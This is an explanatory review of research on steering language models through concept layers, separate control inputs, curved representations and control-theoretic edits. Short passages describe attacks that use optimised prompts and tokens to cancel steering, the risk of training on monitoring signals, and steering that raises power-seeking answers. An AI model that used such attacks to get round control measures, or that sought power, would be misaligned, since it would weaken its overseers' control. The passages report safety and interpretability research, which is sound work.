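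The researchers did not train an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the concept layer, so at full size Steerling can only be compared with other companies' models. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests. LLaMA-2 7B and DeepSeek 7B scored 48.2% and 49.3%, while four other models scored between 60.0% and 67.3%. These models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Steerling's score is about 11% below the average of all six. The gap was wider among models trained to follow instructions. Steerling scored 33.6% on six tests, while five similar models averaged 45.4%. Differences in data and training methods could explain much of both gaps.

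### Steering starts before the linear part

The simplest way to steer Steerling would be to change a concept's activation in the final sum. The effect on every word's score would be exactly predictable, but it would favour the same words in every sentence, whether or not they fitted. Madsen and colleagues instead edit the latent vectors in earlier layers:

h ← h + γK_c / ‖K_c‖.

They apply this at every masked position and at every layer from a chosen one onwards. They set the strength γ for each concept so that the largest direct effect on any word's score is the same for all concepts. In the example, one unit along the law direction raises the score of "judge" by 2, so a target of 4 requires γ = 2.

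Later layers can then fit the concept into a sentence, but they process the edit nonlinearly before it reaches the concept layer, so the formula for contributions no longer predicts the result. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows how irregular this processing can be in common language models. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. In a purely linear output layer, the effects of two edits on the scores would add.

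Adding the embedding K_c may not activate concept c, because K_c determines which words the concept promotes, while a separate network, f, detects the concept in h. Park and colleagues drew the same distinction between the vector used to change a concept and the vector used to read it. After Steerling's first stage of training, about a third of its concepts never activated at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues associate this problem with less common concepts.

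To address this, they trained the model while steering it. In four short phases, they added concept embeddings to the latent vectors of tokens that expressed those concepts, and used two extra losses. One rewarded the model for activating the concept at the edited positions, and the other for assigning probability to the concept's characteristic words. Unlike the straightness penalties, these losses directly reward the model's response to an edit.

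Another language model evaluated the steering by giving each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for its quality. The harmonic mean of the two scores is low if either is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, unsteered | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| First stage, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
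| First stage, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the text was worse. After further training, steering scored nearly as well overall as prompting had on the earlier model. Prompting may also work better on the later model, but the comparison does not include that.

Only part of the improvement seems to have come from training the model to respond to steering. In a shorter experiment on a different data mixture with more mathematics, further training without the steering phases raised the concept score from 1.07 to 1.21. Adding those phases raised it to 1.24 and increased quality from 0.99 to 1.14, with little effect on standard tests. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) had earlier tested 100 concepts on the released model. Steering raised the average concept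 score from 0.02 to 0.78 and reduced quality from 1.63 to 1.37.

None of these comparisons includes an ordinary steering vector fitted after training to the same network without a concept layer. The comparisons show that people can steer Steerling towards many of its concepts, but not that the linear layer makes it easier to steer than a normal model.

Subtracting a concept's contribution to suppress it can also promote unrelated words. In the example, subtracting law's contribution lowers "judge" and "order" but raises "recipe" by 1.8, because law's contribution to "recipe" was negative. In Steerling, suppressing a concept about publishing this way promoted words such as "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues therefore subtract only positive contributions, which would leave "recipe" at −1.0. This nonlinear method works better because it leaves the negative contributions in place.

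### Whether the names drive the behaviour

*Steerling-8B*, a short LessWrong post by the user simulus, objects that training with a loss on concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The post calls this kind of training an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same internal signals that people use to monitor it.

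A known concept's activation multiplies a vector that goes directly into the word scores, so changing the activation changes the scores by a known amount. This holds only if the remainder stays fixed during the edit, because recalculating it would restore the original h. The causal effect answers the narrowest version of the objection, but it may be small, and the concept may not mean what its name suggests. The breakdown also begins at the concept layer, so it can show that the law concept favoured "judge" but not why the 32 layers before it activated that concept.

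An activation can also carry information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. To limit leakage, they replace the predicted activations with the true labels, always at the start of training and then at random, less often later. This reduces how much the word-prediction loss can train the activations to carry other information.

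*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test for leakage in image classifiers. Researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, so a model that relies on the concepts' meanings should do no better than chance. Steerling could not pass the usual form of this test. Its discovered concepts and remainder can carry everything needed to predict words, so it could do well even if its named concepts were meaningless.

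Experiments by Madsen and colleagues suggest that this is a real possibility. For a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, they either continued to substitute true labels half the time or phased the substitution out. The model predicted text equally well in both cases, but its concepts fitted their names much less closely when the substitution was phased out. Another language model rated, from 1 to 5, how well the words promoted by each concept matched its name, and the average was about 3.7 with the true labels kept and 2.6 with them phased out. Steerling scored 3.77, so its embeddings mostly promote appropriate words, but with clear exceptions.

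The model's concept loss of 0.002 is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. If each passage had ten labels, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 10/33,732, would have a loss of 0.0027.

Tests of behaviour are more informative, but their results are mixed. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) shows that suppressing concepts can steer the model away from giving instructions for making explosives. But *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that mechanistic methods, including overwriting Steerling's concept activations, could not correct language models' errors.

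*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) used Steerling's concept contributions to study why certain examples in the prompt made the model more overconfident. The largest changes in contribution were mostly in generic concepts about procedures and reasoning, not in medical ones. The generic concepts could be causing the overconfidence, or they could be carrying information that their names leave out. Suppressing them and measuring overconfidence again would help show which explanation is right.

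### Steering through a separate input

MANCELLE-3B gives users named controls without requiring its latent space to be linear. Castillo, Liu and colleagues built it from two connected networks (*Steerable by Design*, 2026). An encoder receives a list of features that the next passage should or should not have, and a decoder writes the text. The decoder can read the encoder's output, but the text cannot change that output. Instructions in a prompt lack this protection because they share an input with other text.

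The features come from a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the language model Gemma 3. Castillo and colleagues filtered its 65,536 features and grouped them into 844 units with descriptions. For each training passage, they computed which units were active and gave the encoder some of the active and inactive ones. The decoder can use this information about upcoming text to reduce its prediction loss. To make the information more useful, they also spliced passages together so that the preceding text was less predictive of what came next.

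The decoder also learns to predict the features of the next passage. Without steering, it uses its own predictions as the signal. To steer, the researchers mix these predictions with a target. They can compute the target by subtracting the average features of texts without a concept from those of texts with it, as for an ordinary steering vector, or they can use a trained network to convert a one-sentence description into features. In both cases the target is a vector, but it passes through a nonlinear encoder, and the effects of two targets need not add.

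### Results on AxBench

AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) is a benchmark for comparing ways of steering language models. A language model gives each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing a concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. Steering vectors did poorly compared with fine-tuning or asking for the concept in the prompt. The vectors come from contrasting pairs of replies. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which follows the AxBench approach, uses 72 pairs per concept.

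Castillo and colleagues tested MANCELLE-3B on 100 AxBench concepts. It expressed them more strongly than Pythia-2.8B, an older model of similar size, whether Pythia was controlled with prompts, steering vectors or separate fine-tuning for each concept. Steering vectors came close only at strengths that ruined Pythia's text. MANCELLE expressed the concepts about as strongly as two newer models, Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, did when prompted, but its overall quality was lower. Those models had trained on more than 20 times as many tokens.

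One simple baseline steered more strongly than MANCELLE. It was Pythia fine-tuned on conversations that demonstrated steering, with the concept named in the prompt. The researchers think the comparison favours Pythia, but it still shows that an ordinary network can learn to follow a concept signal without a special input or a linear concept layer.

MANCELLE's main advantage appeared when attackers added text meant to cancel the steering. The researchers tried three attacks on 50 concepts. In the first, a language model proposed and refined additions to the prompt. In the second, they used reinforcement learning to train a model to write these additions. In the third, they used gradient descent to optimise four artificial token vectors, which need not correspond to real words.

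| Steered model | Concept score kept, refined prompts | Concepts defeated by trained attacker | Concept score kept, artificial tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, target from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| MANCELLE-3B, target from a description | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81% |
| Pythia, trained to follow a concept prompt | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33–42% |
| Pythia, trained to follow a list of features | 73% | 11 of 33 | 33–42% |

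The range in the last column covers both Pythia versions and two variants of the attack. Ordinary prompting was much more fragile. Refined prompts reduced its concept score to 26% of the original in Qwen2.5 and 19% in SmolLM3.

In a smaller experiment that controlled for differences in training, Castillo and colleagues compared a 412-million-parameter version of MANCELLE with a conventional model of nearly the same size, trained on the same data. After the attacks, MANCELLE still scored between 1.25 and 1.50 for expressing the concept, while the conventional model scored at most 0.83 with any method. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from the separate input and from training the model with it.

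The protection covers attacks through text. Attackers who could also change vectors that feed directly into 14 of the decoder's layers removed most of the steering. Adding an opposing steering vector to the residual stream also weakened MANCELLE's steering about as much as it weakened steering by the other methods. A text attack might also work through the decoder's own feature predictions, although Castillo and colleagues expect this would require access to the model's internals.

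MANCELLE also scored slightly lower than the comparable Pythia model on general tests (0.317 against 0.338 on a combined score), which the researchers attribute to repeating the training data almost ten times. They repeated it because labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much compute as the training itself.

### Whether control needs linear latents

MANCELLE shows that a model can respond strongly and reliably to named concepts without a penalty or design that makes its latent space linear. Building it still involved linear structure, because its 844 controls began as directions in Gemma's latent space, found with sparse autoencoders, which represent latent vectors as sums of feature directions. But MANCELLE did not have to use the same directions internally.

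The better results all came from models trained with the control signal. Steerling's text improved when it was trained with steering switched on, MANCELLE received feature signals throughout its training, and Pythia became highly steerable by prompt after fine-tuning on steered conversations. The linear output layer makes it possible to calculate exactly how much each concept added to each word's score, which MANCELLE does not allow.

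The published scores for Steerling and MANCELLE are not comparable, because the tests used different concepts, prompts and judges. A fairer test of how linearity affects steering would be to train two copies of one model to respond to the same concept signals, with a linear concept layer in only one, and compare how well people could steer them.

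## When the concept itself is curved

Steerling's concept layer, the anchor penalty and ordinary steering vectors all give a concept one direction, but some concepts don't fit a single direction. For example, no fixed step in latent space can mean "one day later" from every day of the week, because seven of those steps would have to lead back to the start. Researchers have found circles and other curves in language models, and in 2026 several groups tried to steer along them. Anyone designing a training loss has to decide whether to straighten such a concept or leave it curved.

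### Seven days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for concepts that need more than one dimension. They grouped similar feature directions from sparse autoencoders and plotted the latent vectors that each group could reconstruct. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lay in calendar order around circles.

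A feature is irreducible if no shift or rotation splits it into two parts that are independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, but the two coordinates of a point on a circle are not, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved the latent vector to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. When they tried positions all over the plane, the answer depended mainly on the angle. GPT-2 also had the circle but answered only 8 correctly, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate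 with it.

Steering in a straight line works poorly when a concept is curved, as with days of the week arranged around a unit circle. If Monday is at (1, 0) and each later day is 51.4 degrees further round, Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), only 22% of the radius from the centre. The nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, are each 0.81 away, almost as far as neighbouring days are from each other (0.87).

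Adding a fixed vector does no better. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is well outside the circle and 18 degrees back from Thursday towards Wednesday. Averaging the steps over all seven days, as one would to make a steering vector, gives zero because the steps form a closed loop.

A linear probe can read a concept's value exactly even when the concept's representation is curved. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the example of a helix, (t, cos t, sin t), whose first coordinate is the concept's value. Increasing t from 0 to π changes the vector by (π, −2, 0), while increasing it from π to 2π changes the vector by (π, 2, 0). Adding (π, 0, 0) gives the right reading in both cases but moves the vector off the helix. Moving off the helix is harmless if the rest of the network uses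 only the first coordinate, but a probe can't show whether it does.

### Steering along the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (May 2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged the latent vectors at layer 28 for each possible answer, then drew a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the averages. They drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities, after taking square roots so that ordinary distance becomes a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

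Distances along the two curves matched closely. The researchers then steered between every pair of answers and, at 50 points along the way, measured how far the output probabilities were from the nearest point on the behaviour curve.

| Task | Correlation with behaviour distances, along curve | Same, straight line | Departure, curved steering | Departure, straight steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
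| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the model's probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths it jumped between values that are not neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the research company Goodfire's short account of the work, adds that the straight path can make the model predict words that aren't days.

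The researchers also worked backwards, choosing a path along the behaviour curve and searching for latent vectors that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path fitted the latent curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24, so the behaviour only partly determined the shape in that case.

Both kinds of path start and end at the same points and differ only in between. Someone who wants to turn Monday into Thursday can therefore jump directly to the endpoint. The curve matters for graded edits, such as making a person slightly older, and for edits whose right strength is unknown.

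Wurgaft and colleagues found the same pattern in a small video model of a car climbing a hill, where distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight distances. But they calculated the model's "behaviour" from the distances between its latent vector and the average vector for each position, so some of that correlation comes from the method itself. The decoded pictures are better evidence, because they show the car moving smoothly up the hill on the curved path but blurring and then jumping on the straight one. All these tasks have outputs that display the concept directly. The researchers have not tested traits such as refusal or sycophancy, which shape whole replies.

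### Whether anything lies between the days

A smooth curve through the representations of the seven weekdays doesn't show that the model uses the space between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered around the weekday circle at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days, so the circle behaved like seven separate states. Steering at layer 28 gave smoother changes, probably because late layers mostly represent the output. A gradual shift in probability from "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" at that layer doesn't mean the model has a concept halfway between them.

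Time of day is the obvious thing that points between two days on the circle could represent. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues confirmed the shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When prompts asked for an hour, steering along the circle had almost no effect on the model's answer. A step of the same length along a direction outside the circle that separated late times from early ones changed the answer by one to two hours.

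The space between days also did not fill up when a text was ambiguous between two days, or in about 33,000 excerpts from the web. Editing weekdays therefore requires seven target points and their order, and the curve adds little. Ages or a car's position may really be continuous, but Gupta and colleagues did not test those.

### Curved edits for behaviours and personas

Curved steering can be written as a small change to the usual formula. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which concerns image generators, an encoder e estimates where a latent vector x lies on a curve γ, and the edit is

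x′ = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x)).

If γ is a straight line with direction w, the added part is αw for every x, which is ordinary steering. If γ is curved, the added part depends on the starting point.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, March 2026) applies this idea to behaviours using kernel PCA, which finds the main directions of variation among polynomial combinations of the coordinates. The method maps the latent vector into the space of those directions, takes a straight step there and maps the result approximately back. It then restores whatever part of the original vector the mapping lost. INNSteer is similar but uses an invertible network instead of polynomials.

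In tests on artificial points from spheres, straight and curved steering did about equally well when the spheres were large and therefore nearly flat, but curved steering did better as the spheres got smaller. Results on language models were mixed. On multiple-choice questions about four behaviours, curved steering had the larger effect in seven of eight comparisons across two small models. In Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the probability of the power-seeking answer by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. On four traits of tone in open-ended replies, curved steering did better in three comparisons, worse in four and equally well in one. In Llama, curved steering raised rudeness by 26 points out of 100, and straight steering raised it by 86.

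The largest gain was for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Phi-3.5-mini, where curved steering had an effect of 93.4 points and straight steering 2.1. Straight steering hardly affected any of the four behaviours in that model, though it worked well on tone. Steering strength has different units in the two spaces, so the straight steps may have been too small for those behaviours.

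To gauge when to expect a benefit, Raval and colleagues also propose dividing the shortest distance along the data by the straight-line distance. With the days of the week on the unit circle, this ratio is 1.38 for Monday and Thursday but only 1.03 for Monday and Tuesday. Their version is harder to interpret because it divides the curved distance after decoding by the straight-line distance between an autoencoder's codes. A decoder that tripled every distance would give a ratio of 3 even with no curvature.

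*PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) found that curved paths between personas gave more coherent intermediate characters than straight ones, mainly where the paper's version of the ratio was high. In Llama-3.1-8B, distance along the curve correctly predicted which of two personas behaved more like a third in 68.2% of cases, compared with 62.1% for straight-line distance and 50% for guessing. Straight-line distance therefore achieved about two-thirds of the curved distance's improvement over guessing.

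### Uneven steering without any curve

Curvature is one possible reason why the same steering vector works on one prompt and fails on another. Gao and colleagues instead attribute this to overlapping concept directions. In their cylindrical model, which does not require curved concepts, the axis is the direction towards a fluent output with the wanted concept. When a steering vector deviates sideways from the axis, the sector it deviates into determines whether the concept appears sooner or is delayed or suppressed.

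The sector is hard to predict because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis. Take three concept directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0. Gaining one unit of the first concept changes the vector by a₁. Losing one unit of each of the other two changes it by −a₂ − a₃, which equals a₁. The same sideways push might help in one case and do harm in the other.

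Gao and colleagues tested this by shrinking the sideways part of their steering vectors. The concept then appeared only at higher strengths, but the text stayed coherent for longer. Prompts with similar axes did not need similar strengths (r = −0.03). This supports the claim that the axis alone cannot predict how a prompt will respond, but it doesn't rule out a prediction that uses more information about the network.

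*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measures curvature using the second derivatives of a behavioural loss with respect to the steering vector. Along the sharpest directions, tiny changes cause large, erratic swings that depend on the input. Steering along them moved behaviour the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition. This curvature is in the model's response, so the concept itself could still be straight.

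These explanations call for different remedies. Sorting the example pairs by starting value and comparing the steps within each group can help to show which explanation applies. If the steps from Monday agree with each other but differ from the steps from Thursday, an edit that follows the curve should help. If the steps from Monday are themselves scattered, following a curve through the days will not help.

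### The case for calling a circle linear

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah responds to Engels and colleagues that "linear" need not mean one-dimensional. He proposes two conditions for linearity, that features combine by addition and that a feature becomes more intense by scaling. A circle can meet both if each day of the week is a ray from the centre, with its angle giving the day and its length the intensity. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a flat plane.

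Rotation then replaces addition as the edit. With positions measured from the circle's centre, the matrix

R = (0.62, −0.78; 0.78, 0.62)

turns every vector by 51.4 degrees. It takes Monday to Tuesday and Thursday to Friday, and seven applications return to the start. Multiplying by R is additive and homogeneous, so "one day later" is an exactly linear operation, although no vector can represent it. If P reads the circle's two coordinates from a latent vector h, using perpendicular directions of length 1, the full edit is

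h′ = h + Pᵀ(R − I)Ph,

which leaves everything outside the plane unchanged.

Some evidence suggests that angles matter more generally. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), probes for four sets of concepts in seven models did nearly as well after every latent vector was scaled to the same length. Probes given only the lengths did little better than chance. These results are consistent with editing latents by rotation, but probing doesn't test whether an edit changes the output.

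Curves are also nearly straight over short distances. On the unit circle, following the tangent for 10 degrees misses the intended point by 0.015, while following it for a whole day, a seventh of the circle, misses by 0.39. An editor can therefore use straight steps if it keeps them small and recalculates the direction after each one.

### Activation-LQR

The same argument applies to the layers that process an edit. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, treat a transformer's layers as the time steps of a control problem. If z(k) is the last token's latent vector at layer k and δz(k) is its distance from a typical vector there, then

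δz(k+1) ≈ A(k) δz(k) + u(k),

where A(k) contains the layer's first derivatives and u(k) is the steering edit. The linear-quadratic regulator, used earlier for robots, then gives the edit

u(k) = (β*(k) − v(k) · z(k)) K(k)v(k).

Here v(k) is an ordinary concept direction of length 1, and β*(k) is the target strength. If the target is 5 and the current reading is 3, the method adds 2K(k)v(k), and if the reading is already 5, it adds nothing. The matrix K(k) accounts for how later layers will propagate the edit.

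Skifstad and colleagues calculate K once and reuse it for every prompt, which works only if A(k) is similar across prompts. They compared the dominant directions of 50 such matrices at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was about 0.5 in the middle layers, even for prompts on one topic. Their error bound includes the square of the distance from the typical vector, so doubling that distance can quadruple that part of the error.

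The table compares Activation-LQR with no steering and with a simpler feedback controller that has the same targets but no model of the layers. The truthfulness score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, while the model is steered for truthfulness.

| Model | Toxic replies | Truthfulness score | MMLU |
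|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 / 0.80 / 0.18% | 48.6 / 58.3 / 67.8 | 51.9 / 50.8 / 48.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 / 0.66 / 0.12% | 46.2 / 63.0 / 63.6 | 64.7 / 64.4 / 65.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 / 0.60 / 0.12% | 53.2 / 61.5 / 76.3 | 78.8 / 75.9 / 71.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 / 0.28 / 0.22% | 55.3 / 78.5 / 84.7 | 82.8 / 79.2 / 75.4% |

The difference between the second and third numbers is the best estimate of what the linear model adds. It is large in some cases, such as truthfulness in Qwen-2.5-14B, and negligible in others. Using the linear model also lowered both Qwen models' MMLU scores by about 7 points. In the toxicity test, MMLU scores hardly changed, but Gemma's text became less predictable to another language model, with perplexity rising from 8.95 to 12.26.

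These results show that ordinary training already makes transformers linear enough near typical inputs for a linear controller to help. They provide less evidence about curved concepts, because the method still assumes one direction per concept at each layer.

### A line, a subspace or a curve

Although none of these studies trained a model with a loss on the shape of a concept, their findings suggest how to choose such a loss and how to notice a bad choice.

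A line suits a concept that a text can have more or less of, such as toxicity. Placing the days of the week on a line in calendar order would put Sunday six steps from Monday, so "one day later" would fail from Sunday to Monday. Keeping only one coordinate of the circle would be worse, because different days can share a value. Tuesday and Sunday, for example, both have a first coordinate of 0.62. If calendar questions still require the circle, the model may also keep it elsewhere and leave the trained line unused. Warning signs are errors that cluster between Sunday and Monday, an average steering vector much shorter than the individual steps, and calendar answers that stay correct after the line is removed.

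Reserving a subspace avoids the break. The subspace penalty of Fraser and Wielopolski did this for hue, without fixing where each colour went. A stricter loss could borrow the formula that Engels and colleagues used to find their circles:

‖Pz − (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)‖²,

where k is the number of the day. This would fix every day's position, so the designer would know the rotation in advance. The main difficulty is choosing the number of dimensions. Two dimensions can hold the days but not a helix, where they would confuse this Monday with the next one. If deleting the subspace leaves the concept intact, the subspace is too small or the model has a second copy. If deleting it damages unrelated abilities, it holds too much. To check that the shape really is a circle, one can fit a rotation to five of the days and see whether it works on the other two.

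Leaving the curve in place does not reduce task performance, but it makes more work for the person steering. Spline methods require labelled examples of each value and the order of the values. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires neither labelled averages nor a prescribed order, and that reliably reached the target answer in four arithmetic tasks. A flexible curve can also overfit the examples, and the edit will then fail on new prompts. If the output changes in sudden steps along the curve, as it did for weekdays, separate target points describe the concept better. If a straight vector of equal length works just as well from every starting value, the curve is unnecessary.
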